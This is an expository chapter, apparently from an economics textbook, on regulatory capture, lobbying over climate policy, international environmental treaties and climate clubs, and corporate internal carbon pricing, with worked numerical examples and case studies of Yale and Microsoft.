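Other scholars accepted more readily that firms can capture regulators than that they usually do. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence. Keohane and colleagues object that such models treat the government as a single body that sells to the highest bidder. They cite research finding that legislators also vote on ideology.

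Stigler's theory also fits airline regulation better than pollution regulation. Airlines may want a regulator who keeps out competitors, but a factory rarely asks for a limit on its own pollution. Stigler treated burdensome rules as exceptions that the same theory could explain. For external harm, the main worry is that an industry will block or weaken rules.

Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) models a politician who loses support from whichever group a policy hurts, and so seldom gives one side everything it wants. He might let an industry charge more than the competitive price, but he stops short of the monopoly price because he would lose more support from angry customers than he would gain from the industry.

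The same reasoning applies to the earlier factory, which could remove 30 of harm in three equal steps costing 2, 6 and 15. The first two steps are worth their cost. Suppose the factory is so much better organized than its neighbours that a politician loses as much support by imposing a cost of 1 on it as by imposing a cost of 2.5 on them. Requiring the first step loses him the equivalent of 5 and gains him 10, so he requires it. The second step would lose him the equivalent of 15 for the same gain, so he leaves it out, and the neighbours still bear 10 of harm that the factory could have removed for 6. If a scandal draws the neighbours' attention and the ratio falls to 1.5, the second step loses him only 9, so he requires that too. In Peltzman's model, rules therefore do some good but too little, and they become stricter when the public is watching.

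### Why polluters may prefer quotas to taxes

Industries also influence which policy tool a government chooses. In *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that polluters prefer direct limits to taxes, even when both reduce pollution by the same amount.

Suppose ten factories each make 10 units of a product at a cost of $8 a unit, including a normal return for their owners. Competition keeps the price at $8. Each unit causes the same pollution, and the government wants total output to fall from 100 units to 80. Customers will buy 80 units at $10. The government can tax each unit at $2 or limit each factory to 8 units.

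| | No rule | Tax of $2 a unit | Quota of 8 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to customers | $8 | $10 | $10 |
| Total output | 100 units | 80 units | 80 units |
| Extra profit per factory | $0 | $0 | $16 |
| Government revenue | $0 | $160 | $0 |

Pollution and prices are the same under the tax and the quota, but the $160 that the government receives under the tax goes to the factories under the quota. The factories earn it as a scarcity profit because the government has made them restrict output as a cartel would. They keep this profit only if the government also stops new factories from opening, the protection that Stigler expected industries to seek.

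The table does not explain why factories would fight the tax, since they earn no extra profit with or without it. Fullerton (2001), in *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies*, attributes their opposition to losses during the transition. When the tax begins, firms lose part of the value of their plants, sell equipment and lay off workers, who may have to move and retrain.

American policy has largely followed the pattern that Buchanan and Tullock described. Keohane and colleagues found that Congress had used standards far more often than taxes or tradeable permits, and had usually made the standards much stricter for new plants than for old ones. This protects existing firms and can increase pollution by keeping old plants running. When the US government did use permits, it nearly always gave them to existing polluters for free. It auctioned less than 3% of the permits in its programme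 for sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. European governments used environmental taxes much more often than permits, but typically set them too low to reduce pollution.

A quota does not prove that polluters got their way, because economists should sometimes prefer quotas too, as Yohe points out in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, a comment on the original article. The earlier lake with a safe limit of 60 tonnes was such a case. Buchanan and Tullock also argued that people who harm one another through their own consumption might vote for equal quotas instead of a tax. Main and Baird (1976), in another comment, found an error in this argument. If people got the tax revenue back in equal shares and valued it fully, everyone in the example would prefer the tax. Equal quotas could win only if people thought the government would waste some of the money. The correction does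 not affect the argument about firms.

### Money, information, careers and shared outlook

Firms can influence officials in several ways, and money is the easiest to measure. Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2026), in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, estimate that American listed companies spend an average of $267,000 a year each on lobbying against climate policy and $195,000 on lobbying for it. Industry often contains two groups with opposite interests, since the companies lobbying against climate policy have more carbon-intensive businesses and those lobbying for it produce more green innovation.

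A firm can capture a regulator without paying anyone if the regulator relies on it for information. A regulator deciding how much of a chemical is safe may depend on the manufacturer for the toxicology, the cost estimates and the engineers who can explain both. DuPont, for example, benefited from a gap of decades between what it knew about PFOA and what regulators knew.

Careers matter because officials and their staff often go on to work for the companies their decisions affect. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, a lobbyist's revenue fell by an average of 24% relative to that of other lobbyists at the time. The fall was immediate, lasted for years and also appeared when the senator's departure was unexpected. The departure does not reduce what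 a lobbyist knows about subjects such as tax law, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. The study does not establish that the connection changed any law, and it concerns Congress rather than regulatory agencies. An official who hopes for a job in industry might even enforce the rules more aggressively, to show companies how useful he would be to them.

The least visible influence on regulators is an outlook they share with the executives they regulate. Both may have studied at the same universities and meet at the same conferences. A regulator can come to see the industry's problems as its executives do, and sincerely believe that a strict rule would be naive. Ethics laws can forbid gifts, but they cannot forbid a shared outlook, which is also hard to distinguish from honest agreement because the executives are sometimes right.

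### Lobbying over the Waxman-Markey bill

The best-known estimate of what lobbying costs the public comes from *The Social Cost of Lobbying Over Climate Policy*, a 2019 study by the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode. It examines the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have created a US cap-and-trade system for greenhouse gases. The bill passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but failed in the Senate.

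Meng and Rode first had to work out which companies would gain from the bill and which would lose. Asking the companies would not have been reliable, so they used a prediction market in which traders bet on whether the United States would adopt such a system. They compared these odds with share prices, according to *Political lobbying and climate policy* from emLab, the Santa Barbara research group where Meng works. If a company's shares rose when the bill became more likely to pass, investors expected the company to gain. In an earlier draft, Meng estimated that the bill would have reduced the total value of listed American companies by $150 billion, or about 1%.

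Meng and Rode then matched these expected gains and losses to lobbying records. According to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from the University of Chicago's energy institute, companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill. Those that expected to gain spent more in total, but those that expected to lose lobbied more effectively. Meng and Rode estimated that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. They put the expected social cost of this 13-point fall at $60 billion, which implies that the bill would have avoided about $460 billion in climate damage.

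The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Nobody can observe what the bill's chances would have been without lobbying, so the 13-point estimate depends on a game-theoretic model of how companies decide what to spend. McMahon, in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*, notes that the records cover only listed companies, which accounted for about 86% of the spending. Other events also affected the bill, including the BP oil spill and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which left the Democrats without the majority they needed to overcome a filibuster.

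Meng and Rode suggest that a government could improve a bill's chances by giving free permits to carefully chosen firms. The scarcity profit that Buchanan and Tullock describe would then be used to buy off opponents. In the example of the ten factories, free permits would cost the treasury up to $160. That is worth paying if the alternative is no law and much more than $160 of harm, but not if the tax would have passed anyway.

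### How to prove capture

People often claim that an industry has captured a regulator because it benefited from a decision. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss ask for much more. Anyone who alleges capture should:

- explain what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could prove wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
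- show that the industry intended this and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

Many claims that a regulator served firms over the public fail because the people making them never explain what policy would have been better. Others show that a firm benefited, but not that the firm caused the decision. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples of rules that may improve safety but also favour large firms. American drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 led many small banks to close because compliance was expensive. Large firms may have gained in both cases, but that does not mean they designed the rules.

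The Environmental Protection Agency's long failure to act on PFOA would not pass the test by itself either. The Toxic Substances Control Act gave the agency so little power that fully independent staff might have done no better, so an accuser would have to show how industry had shaped the Act. The looser guideline set by the team that DuPont and its regulator jointly appointed is a stronger case, because DuPont stood to gain from the guideline and helped choose the people who set it. The accuser would still need to show that the scientific evidence of the time did not support the change.

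Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the industry has made a useful rule less useful. Weak capture is a reason to repair a rule rather than abolish it. Industry lobbied over American clean-air rules for decades, yet the rules' benefits still far exceeded their costs, according to official estimates.

### Does capture give firms a duty to act?

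A firm that lobbies to weaken a public rule is unlikely to correct the harm voluntarily. This weakens a common argument for having firms correct more of their own harm, which is that the public must rely on an industry's conscience once the industry has captured its regulator. Suppose the original factory, which would lose 10 by going clean, spends 4 on lobbying to defeat a smoke tax. Its managers are unlikely to then give up the 10 by choice. If they write their own standard instead, it will probably be as lenient as the one they would have lobbied for, and they save the 4. They may also present it as a reason why no law is needed.

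Managers also answer to fewer people than regulators do. An American agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and defend its reasons in court, and voters can replace the politicians who oversee it. A company can set or change an internal limit in a private meeting.

Supporters of correction by firms reply that owners, employees and customers can restrain a firm even when the state does not, and that lobbyists cannot win them over as easily as they can a committee chairman. Shareholders who care about the firm's neighbours can vote for a cleaner process, as Hart and Zingales propose. Employees often know about a harm before any regulator does, and a firm that struggles to replace them has to take their objections seriously. Customers who object can buy from another firm.

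But these groups have some of the same weaknesses as voters. A shareholder with 0.001% of a company gains almost nothing by investigating it, and a customer who gets a good frying pan may never hear about the river polluted in making it. Employees know more but depend on the company for their wages. DuPont's executives overruled their own medical and legal departments. Private pressure is most likely to work when the harm is easy to see and a few large shareholders or scarce specialists can threaten to leave.

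The argument from capture works better for firms that took no part in the capture. If a trade association defeats a smoke tax over one member's objections, that member can't cite the law as proof that the public chose to allow the smoke. However, it still has to survive competition from the other members. For the firms that lobbied, Heath's duty to stop opposing rules that would correct the harm is more useful.

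### Remedies

Stigler thought it was pointless to preach to captured regulators. He compared criticizing the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railways to criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries. Reformers who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and stop rewarding commissioners for serving the railways.

Simple rules make favours to industry harder to hide. If the rule is one tax per tonne for every factory, a journalist can easily see when an industry has been exempted. If the regulator negotiates a separate technology standard for each type of boiler, only the boiler makers and their customers may understand what it has given away. Simple rules also make the regulator less dependent on firms for information. Their drawback is that they treat different firms alike, as in Shavell's example of a single safety standard. They also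 don't prevent a tax from being set too low overall, as the low European rates showed.

A legislature friendly to an industry can leave a strict law in place but cut the budget for inspectors. Independent funding, such as a fee on firms set by statute, makes this harder, especially if firms cannot reduce the fee by complaining or moving to another regulator. But an agency that does not need the legislature's money is less accountable to voters.

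Disclosing lobbying, meetings and scientific evidence makes it easier for citizens to find out what firms are asking for, which Stigler expected to help. Meng and Rode could do their study only because American law requires companies to report their lobbying. But few consumers will read a register to save $1.23, so disclosure depends on journalists, campaigners or rival firms using it.

Citizen suits let those people act on the information. The Clean Air Act allows private citizens to sue a polluter that breaks its limits, and to sue the Environmental Protection Agency if it neglects a compulsory duty under the Act. A captured agency therefore cannot protect a polluter just by doing nothing. The suits are much less useful when the industry has weakened the limit itself, because a factory that meets a weak limit has broken no law. They can also be expensive, and the people who bring them may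 choose cases that the wider public would consider unimportant.

Competing regulators can help or do harm, depending on whether firms can choose between them. If a state and a national agency can each act against the same factory, the factory has to win over both. But if the factory can choose its regulator, the agencies have a reason to compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders could change their federal supervisor by changing their type of charter, and some supervisors depended on fees from the institutions they oversaw. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Congress abolished that office after the crisis.

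## Who can correct a harm that crosses borders?

A government that no industry has captured may still ignore a harm if the victims live abroad. Suppose the smoke from the original factory drifts evenly over ten countries of equal size, so that each bears 3 of the total harm of 30. Going clean would cost the factory 10. A government that counts only its own citizens' losses would compare that cost with a benefit of 3 and not require the factory to go clean. If it taxed the smoke according to the harm at home, the factory would pay the tax of 3 rather than spend 10 to go clean.

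Even for a very large country, carbon dioxide emissions do much less harm at home than worldwide. *Social Cost of Carbon*, a 2020 report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that federal estimates counting only harm inside the United States were about one-seventh of earlier estimates that counted harm worldwide.

Coase would reply that the other nine countries could pay for the clean process. But *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) points out that a bargain between countries needs someone to enforce it, and no court can force a country to keep its word. Countries can sometimes avoid this problem by dividing up a resource, though they can't divide the atmosphere. Iceland, for example, claimed four miles of sea in 1930 and 200 miles by 1975, which let it keep out foreign boats and manage its fish better.

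### Why treaties tend to be small or weak

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) examines what a treaty can achieve if countries stay in it only while membership serves their own interests. In his model, a treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

In a simplified version, ten identical countries can each remove one unit of pollution. Removing a unit costs a country 2.5 and gives each of the ten countries a benefit of 1.

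| Countries that act | Net gain for each one that acts | Gain for each one that does not | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 30 |
| 10 | 7.5 | None left | 75 |

No country acts alone, because it would spend 2.5 to gain 1. A treaty among three countries is stable. If one member left, the other two would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would get nothing instead of 0.5. A fourth country would not join, because it gets 3 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining. The treaty therefore produces a total net benefit of 22.5, compared with 75 if all ten countries acted.

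The members of a full treaty could not keep each other in by threatening to end it if anyone left. The remaining nine would each gain 6.5 by continuing and nothing by stopping, so nobody would believe the threat.

Barrett's own model is less stark, because the first cuts in pollution are cheap and every country makes some of them without a treaty. In a 1995 report for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, he worked through an example with ten countries. Again only three sign, and each cuts three times as much as a country that stays out. Total net benefits rise from 38,000 without the treaty to 57,200 with it, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation, so the treaty achieves only about 12% of the possible gain.

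Larger treaties are possible, but often in cases where countries have little to gain from them. If a unit of abatement cost 9.5 in the simplified example, all ten countries would have to act before any of them benefited. Each would stay in, since one departure would end the treaty, but the total gain would be only 5. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998), which uses a similar linear model, finds that three countries are too many to sustain cooperation on some problems, while even 200 can sustain it on others. International trade can also make stable treaties larger, according to *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* (2013), but a larger treaty doesn't necessarily cut emissions by much more.

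These models leave out a good deal, including differences in countries' size and wealth and some voters' concern for foreigners. Still, governments' early climate promises went much as the models predict. Participants at a 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each adopted the target for themselves, and none met it. Global emissions had risen by 32% by 2004.

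### Why Montreal worked and Kyoto did not

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. Ten years later, in the Kyoto Protocol, they set limits on greenhouse gases. Barrett (2008) compares the two treaties in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* and argues that a treaty must at the same time attract members, make them comply and require large cuts. Negotiators often achieve one of these by giving up another.

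The Kyoto Protocol set a target for industrialized countries to cut their emissions by about 5% on average between 2008 and 2012. The United States stayed out, partly because it feared leakage, the movement of a harmful activity to places or firms that a rule does not cover. China and India joined, but the treaty did not limit their emissions. Russia's limit was far above its actual emissions. Canada promised to emit 6% less than in 1990, but by 2005 its emissions were 30% above that target.

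Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a penalty of 30%. But every country had to agree to its own limit for that period, so it could insist on one loose enough to cancel the penalty. Canada announced in 2011 that it would withdraw from the protocol.

Protecting the ozone layer was an easier problem. The damage was severe, including deaths from skin cancer, and replacing CFCs cost relatively little. The companies that made CFCs, of which DuPont was the largest, were also the best placed to make the substitutes, so the Montreal Protocol gave them a new market when it phased out CFCs.

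The negotiators also gave countries reasons to join. Members were to ban trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them. The threat was credible because the ban would also stop production from moving to non-members. According to Barrett, the threat was enough, and members never had to impose the ban. Developing countries had to phase out CFCs too, but they got more time, and rich countries paid their costs through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

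Because CFCs are greenhouse gases, the Montreal Protocol also helped the climate. Barrett cites a 2007 study that found the treaty had already cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times the Kyoto Protocol's target.

Montreal's trade ban would be hard to copy for carbon. A customs officer can turn away a refrigerator because it contains CFCs, but a steel bar does not contain the carbon dioxide that the mill emitted. Montreal's negotiators also planned to ban products made with CFCs but not containing them, but dropped the idea when experts judged it unworkable.

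### Climate clubs

Countries can charge imports for the carbon emitted in making them, which reduces leakage. They can also impose trade penalties on countries that refuse to cut emissions, whatever those countries export.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed the second in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. In the simplified ten-country example, joining costs a country 2.5 and brings it a benefit of 1, so a penalty above 1.5 is enough to make it join. Suppose each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.3. The hard part is getting the first six members, because a smaller club can't impose a large enough penalty. Three members, for example, can impose only 0.9, so the other seven countries stay out. Once six members impose 1.8, a seventh joins, and each new member raises the penalty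 for the remaining countries until all ten are in.

Nordhaus modelled the world's main regions and found that, without penalties for non-members, only treaties with small emissions cuts were stable. Small tariffs on non-members were enough to hold together a large club with much deeper cuts.

The example assumes that tariffs cost the members nothing, but tariffs may raise prices at home and provoke retaliation. Barrett, writing before Nordhaus's proposal, warned that more severe penalties are usually less believable. He also asked who should decide what each country owes. If a few rich countries set the terms, poorer ones may see the tariff as bullying and respond with tariffs of their own.

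### Europe's border charge and the shipping vote

Since January 2026, the European Union has applied a carbon charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, to imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. The 2023 regulation that created it, amended in 2025, requires importers to buy certificates for the emissions from producing these goods. The certificate price follows the price of EU emission permits, and sales of certificates for 2026 imports begin in February 2027. The charge starts small because European producers still get many of their permits free and importers receive a matching deduction, which shrinks to nothing by 2034.

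Importers can also deduct a carbon price that the producer has already paid abroad. This gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon, because if they tax their own steelmakers, they keep money that would otherwise go to Europe.

But the incentive covers only what a country sells to the EU. A company with one clean mill and one dirty mill can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without cutting its emissions. European steelmakers also get no rebate on exports, so they can still lose sales outside the EU to competitors that pay nothing for carbon.

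Ships are harder to regulate, because owners can choose where to register them and much of their pollution occurs on the high seas. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations' shipping agency, approved a plan to charge large ships that miss emission standards for their fuel. Owners would pay $100 or $380 for each excess tonne of emissions, depending on how far the ship missed the standard. The United States threatened tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees against countries that supported the plan. In October 2025, governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the final decision for a year, and no global charge is in force. This suggests that a powerful country can use trade penalties to block an agreement as well as to keep countries in one.

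The EU makes ships that use its ports buy emission permits. The permits must cover all emissions from voyages between EU ports, but only half of those from voyages to or from countries outside the EU.

### Do multinationals move their pollution?

A multinational can shift production more cheaply than most companies because it already has plants abroad. Ben-David, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Exporting Pollution*, studied where 1,970 large listed companies from 48 countries emitted carbon dioxide between 2008 and 2015. The companies had reported their emissions, country by country, to CDP, a charity that collects environmental data for investors. Ben-David and colleagues used ratings by local business leaders to measure how strict each country's environmental rules and enforcement were. They compared companies from stricter home countries with companies from looser ones in the same industry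 and year, allowing for company size.

When a company's home country had rules one standard deviation stricter, a typical difference between the home countries, its direct emissions were 29% lower at home but up to 43% higher abroad. Worldwide, they were 14% lower, or about 441,000 tonnes a year for the average company. These figures suggest that strict national rules reduce total pollution, but by less than the drop in domestic emissions.

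The worldwide figure, a 14% reduction, is the least certain. The average company emitted 1.85 million tonnes at home and 1.3 million abroad, so a 29% fall at home and a 43% rise abroad would almost cancel out. The 14% comes from a separate estimate, and percentage effects like these need not add up in tonnes. It also leaves out emissions from suppliers and other indirect sources. When Ben-David and colleagues included these, the reduction fell by about half, though only about 40% of the companies had reported them.

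In the six dirtiest industries, which include electricity, oil refining, metals and air transport, strict home rules were not associated with any measurable reduction in emissions at home or worldwide, and the increase abroad was about twice as strong as in other industries. These six made up only 6.5% of observations with a known industry but about half of direct emissions, so the overall 14% reduction may come in large part from companies with low emissions.

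Companies seem to have responded more to their home country's rules than to those of other countries. They emitted more abroad when home rules became stricter, but Ben-David and colleagues found no evidence that a country attracted more pollution by loosening its own rules.

In a comment published with the article, the economist Dennis Novy warns against treating these correlations as cause and effect. Countries with strict rules also tend to have high wages, so companies may have moved factories abroad to save on labour. Companies that report to CDP are also larger than most multinationals and have more institutional investors, who may press them to behave well. Companies that don't report might move more of their pollution abroad.

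Companies with above-average governance scores, which rate boards, executive pay and shareholder rights, did not follow the pattern. They cut emissions at home more when rules there were strict, and did not emit more abroad. Ben-David and colleagues suggest that these companies' managers may take a longer view, or their shareholders may care more about pollution.

### When a firm's restraint lowers total harm

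A multinational can apply one standard at all its plants, for instance by charging each the same internal price per tonne. A single regulator usually can't require this, because its power stops at the border.

A company that does so may override a foreign government that has knowingly accepted dirtier air for the sake of jobs. That is a reason to hesitate if the pollution stays in that country, but the government has much less claim to decide how much carbon dioxide other countries should accept.

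Competition is the harder problem. Suppose a company in a country with no carbon rules makes 100 units a year and emits 1 tonne per unit, while its rivals there emit 1.5. The company could close the plant, and rivals would replace 80 of the units. It could sell the plant to a rival that would run it as before. Or it could install a process that emits only 0.2 tonnes per unit, which would raise its price slightly and reduce its sales by 10 units.

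| Company's choice | Its own emissions | Additional emissions by rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 tonnes | 0 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Close the plant | 0 tonnes | 120 tonnes | 120 tonnes |
| Sell the plant | 0 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Clean up the process | 18 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 33 tonnes |

The company could report zero emissions after closing or selling the plant, but neither would help the climate. Its restraint lowers total harm only if

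its own reduction > extra units made by rivals × harm per unit.

For the closure, this means rivals must replace fewer than 67 of the 100 units. That is more likely if they lack the capacity, skills or raw materials to expand, or if customers can easily do without the product. Cleaning up the process works better because the company keeps most of its customers, but only if the cleanup doesn't raise its price much. A border charge helps by making dirtier rivals pay for their carbon when they sell to the same customers. The company's standard also has to cover its suppliers. Otherwise, the company can meet it by buying its dirtiest inputs instead of making them.

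Strict global standards do not necessarily make a company less valuable. Ben-David and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Dowell and colleagues, which found that companies with strict global standards had higher market values relative to their assets than companies that met only local standards. But this may be because successful companies can more easily afford strict standards.

A company can do more by making prevention cheaper for everyone. If new technology cut the cost of abatement in the ten-country example from 2.5 to 0.9, every country would gain by acting alone, and the total gain would be 91 without any treaty. A smaller cut, to 1.5, would lower the total gain from 22.5 to 17, because two countries would be enough for a stable treaty and a third would stay out. Real governments would probably respond less mechanically, but the contrast helps explain why substitutes for ozone-depleting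 chemicals mattered so much. Once companies could make them at a modest cost, governments had much less reason to leave the problem to someone else.

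## Can a firm put a price on its own harm?

A company that wants to hold all its plants to one standard, whatever the local law, must decide how much money it will give up to avoid a given amount of harm. Many companies do this for greenhouse gases with an internal price, a charge per tonne that they apply in their own planning and budgets. Like a tax, this charge means local managers can look for the cheapest ways to cut emissions, so head office doesn't have to find them.

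### A shadow price, a fee and an implicit price

Suppose a factory needs a new boiler. The dirty model saves $4 million over its life but emits 100,000 more tonnes of carbon dioxide than the clean one, so the company saves $40 for each extra tonne. If the company uses a shadow price, it adds a charge for emissions when comparing the two models, although nobody pays it. At $30 a tonne, the charge comes to $3 million and the dirty boiler still looks better. At $50, it comes to $5 million and the clean boiler looks better. Any price below $40 doesn't change the choice.

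That calculation leaves out timing. If the $4 million comes at the start and the emissions are spread evenly over 20 years, a company that discounts future costs at 5% a year would need a fixed price of about $64 to change its choice. A price that starts just above $40 and rises by 5% a year would also change the choice. *How internal carbon pricing can support capital allocation and risk management*, from WBCSD, a business association for sustainable development, recommends rising prices for long-lived assets for a similar reason.

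With an internal fee, head office charges the factory for each tonne it emits and can spend the proceeds on cutting emissions elsewhere in the company. The company loses nothing by the transfer, but the fee counts against the factory's manager if head office judges him on profit after the fee. A shadow price affects only investment decisions, while a fee also gives the manager a reason to turn down the heating. Net Zero Climate's *Guidelines for setting a net zero aligned internal carbon price* (2025) warn that shadow prices lack enforcement, but also note that a real charge can be politically difficult to introduce and has to be high enough to have an effect.

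A company derives an implicit price from what it has spent on cutting emissions. If it spent $3 million on measures that avoided 60,000 tonnes, its implicit price is $50 a tonne. FM magazine's *Driving down carbon emissions with internal pricing* describes a version in which the company sets a target and estimates the investment needed to reach it. Either way, the figure measures the cost of preventing emissions, not the harm they cause. A company that has made only the cheapest cuts will arrive at a low price, which gives it little reason to make more expensive ones.

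Lyu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Climate Into Corporate Finance*, classified the internal carbon prices that listed companies reported to CDP, the environmental data charity, between 2014 and 2021. About 53% were shadow prices and 17% were implicit prices. The rest came mainly from fees, permit trading between a company's own units, and purchases of carbon credits. Shadow prices, which nobody pays, had the highest median, at $33 a tonne, compared with $20 to $22 for fees and internal trading.

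### From a harm to a decision

The company first has to choose which harm to price. It can use one price per tonne of carbon dioxide at every site, but a single worldwide price for water would be wrong almost everywhere, because a litre matters more in a desert than in Norway.

Next the firm has to measure the harm. Companies usually sort their emissions into Scope 1, from their own chimneys and vehicles; Scope 2, from producing the energy they buy; and Scope 3, from their suppliers and from customers using their products. The method of measurement can matter more than the price. According to Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), the company's Scope 2 emissions in the 2024 financial year were about 10 million tonnes based on the local grids that supplied it, but 0.26 million after counting its contracts and certificates for renewable power. A charge of $15 a tonne would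 come to $149 million on the first figure and $4 million on the second.

The company then sets the price and chooses which decisions to apply it to. It may include new buildings but not acquisitions, or air travel but not the steel it buys.

Finally, someone should check whether the price has changed anything. The simplest method is to record what each unit would have chosen without it. If the company has bought only the boilers, trucks and buildings it would have bought anyway, the price has prevented no harm. This record can understate the effect, because engineers who know about the price may never propose a dirty boiler.

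### Subtracting the public price

Governments already charge for some emissions. A firm that ignores this and adds the full harm on top counts part of the harm twice. The internal price should cover only the residual harm:

internal price = harm per tonne − public price already paid per tonne.

Suppose the factory pays a carbon tax of $30 a tonne and each tonne does $35 of harm, so the right internal price is $5. The two charges add $3.5 million to the cost of the dirty boiler, which is less than the $4 million it saves, so the company should buy it. If the company used an internal price of $35, the two charges would total $65 a tonne and it would buy the clean boiler, spending an extra $4 million to avoid $3.5 million of harm.

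In practice, companies are much more likely to charge themselves too little than too much. The World Bank's *Direct Carbon Pricing Covers Nearly One Third of Global Emissions* (2026) reports that public carbon prices average nearly $21 a tonne and cover just over 29% of emissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates the harm at $190 a tonne, so even a firm paying the average price doesn't pay for most of the harm its emissions cause.

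The rule needs a correction where a government fixes total emissions with a cap. If the factory buys the clean boiler, it needs fewer permits, and another polluter can use the spare ones. Total emissions then stay the same unless the government later tightens the cap or the company buys the spare permits and cancels them.

### Forecasting a tax or accepting a cost

Two companies can use the same internal price for different reasons. One may expect a future tax and not want to own a boiler that will become expensive to run, while the other accepts a cost that it doesn't expect any law to impose.

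The difference affects the choice of boiler. Suppose each tonne does $60 of harm, and the company sees a 50% chance that a $60 tax will apply throughout the boiler's life. A company that only wants to protect its profits would use a price of $30 and buy the dirty model. A company that accepts responsibility for the harm would use $60 in total and buy the clean one, even if it were sure no tax was coming.

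Friedman could not object to the first company, which is forecasting its costs. Its price may still reduce emissions before the law does, but the price depends on how likely the law seems. Lyu and colleagues found that American companies became less likely to use an internal price after the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris climate agreement. The harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide had not changed, so at least some of these companies had probably been forecasting their own costs.

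Four carmakers' prices from 2021, which Lyu and colleagues compare, show how much the basis can vary within one industry:

| Company | Price per tonne | Basis and reach |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | About $500 | EU penalties for fleet emissions; only new cars sold in Europe |
| Nissan | About $194 | The carbon savings expected from investments |
| Ford | About $32 | The price of EU permits; trading among its EU sites |
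| Hyundai | About $30, rising to $100 by 2050 | Forecasts of carbon markets and regulation; all business units |

Volkswagen's price, which looks by far the most demanding, reflects a penalty that European law already imposes. Ford's matches the cost of a permit, so under the residual-harm rule it adds nothing to the public price. Audi of America gave the other kind of reason. Its sustainability director, Spencer Reeder, said in Trellis' *How to start using an internal carbon price* that he saw no federal carbon tax coming and that the company was acting "to take responsibility for our own carbon".

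### Yale's experiment

Yale University tested whether a carbon price requires money to change hands. *Lessons from first campus carbon-pricing scheme* (Gillingham, Carattini and Esty, 2017) describes a 2015–16 pilot that divided 20 buildings into four groups and used a price of $40 a tonne, roughly the US government's estimate of the harm at the time.

Building Design + Construction's *Yale launches carbon charge pilot program* explains that units in one group received only information about their energy use, how it compared with past years and how much they would have owed. The other three groups faced real charges. In one, a building paid or gained according to whether it met a target for cutting emissions. In another, the payment depended on how the building compared with the group's average. In the last, a building got part of its charge back to spend on saving energy.

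Yale buildings that faced a carbon charge cut their energy use more than those that did not. The changes were mostly small and cheap, according to the Carbon Pricing Leadership Coalition's *Yale Tries a Carbon Tax* (2017). Some halls offered students prizes for saving energy, and some managers found they had been heating empty rooms that central administrators would not have known about.

With only about five buildings in each group, the pilot could not reliably show which design worked best. A campus is also a favorable place for such a test. Gillingham remarked that people there are excited to try new things, and Yale would not lose students to a rival university with lower heating costs. Yale was satisfied enough to extend the charge in July 2017 to more than 250 buildings, which produced nearly 70% of its emissions, according to the Green Fiscal Policy Network's *Yale launches carbon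 charge for campus buildings and departments* (2017).

### Microsoft's fee and Microsoft's emissions

Microsoft has charged its divisions for carbon since 2012. In its 2020 report, Microsoft stressed that this was not a "shadow fee", because each division pays it and the money funds environmental improvements. The fee at first excluded most Scope 3 emissions, which Microsoft added at a lower rate from the 2021 financial year. Microsoft (2022) announced that the redesigned fee would rise to $100 a tonne for business travel, with further increases until 2030. Trellis' *Microsoft, Autodesk and SwissRe among companies with highest internal carbon fees* gives the rates as $100 for business travel and $15 for everything else.

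Over the same period, Microsoft's emissions grew substantially:

| | 2020 financial year | 2025 financial year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total emissions | 13.1 million tonnes | 21.1 million tonnes | Up 62% |
| Capital goods, such as buildings and servers | 3.4 million tonnes | 9.0 million tonnes | Up 163% |
| Business travel | 0.33 million tonnes | 0.24 million tonnes | Down 27% |
| Revenue | $143 billion | $282 billion | Up 97% |
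| Emissions per $1 million of revenue | 91 tonnes | 75 tonnes | Down 18% |

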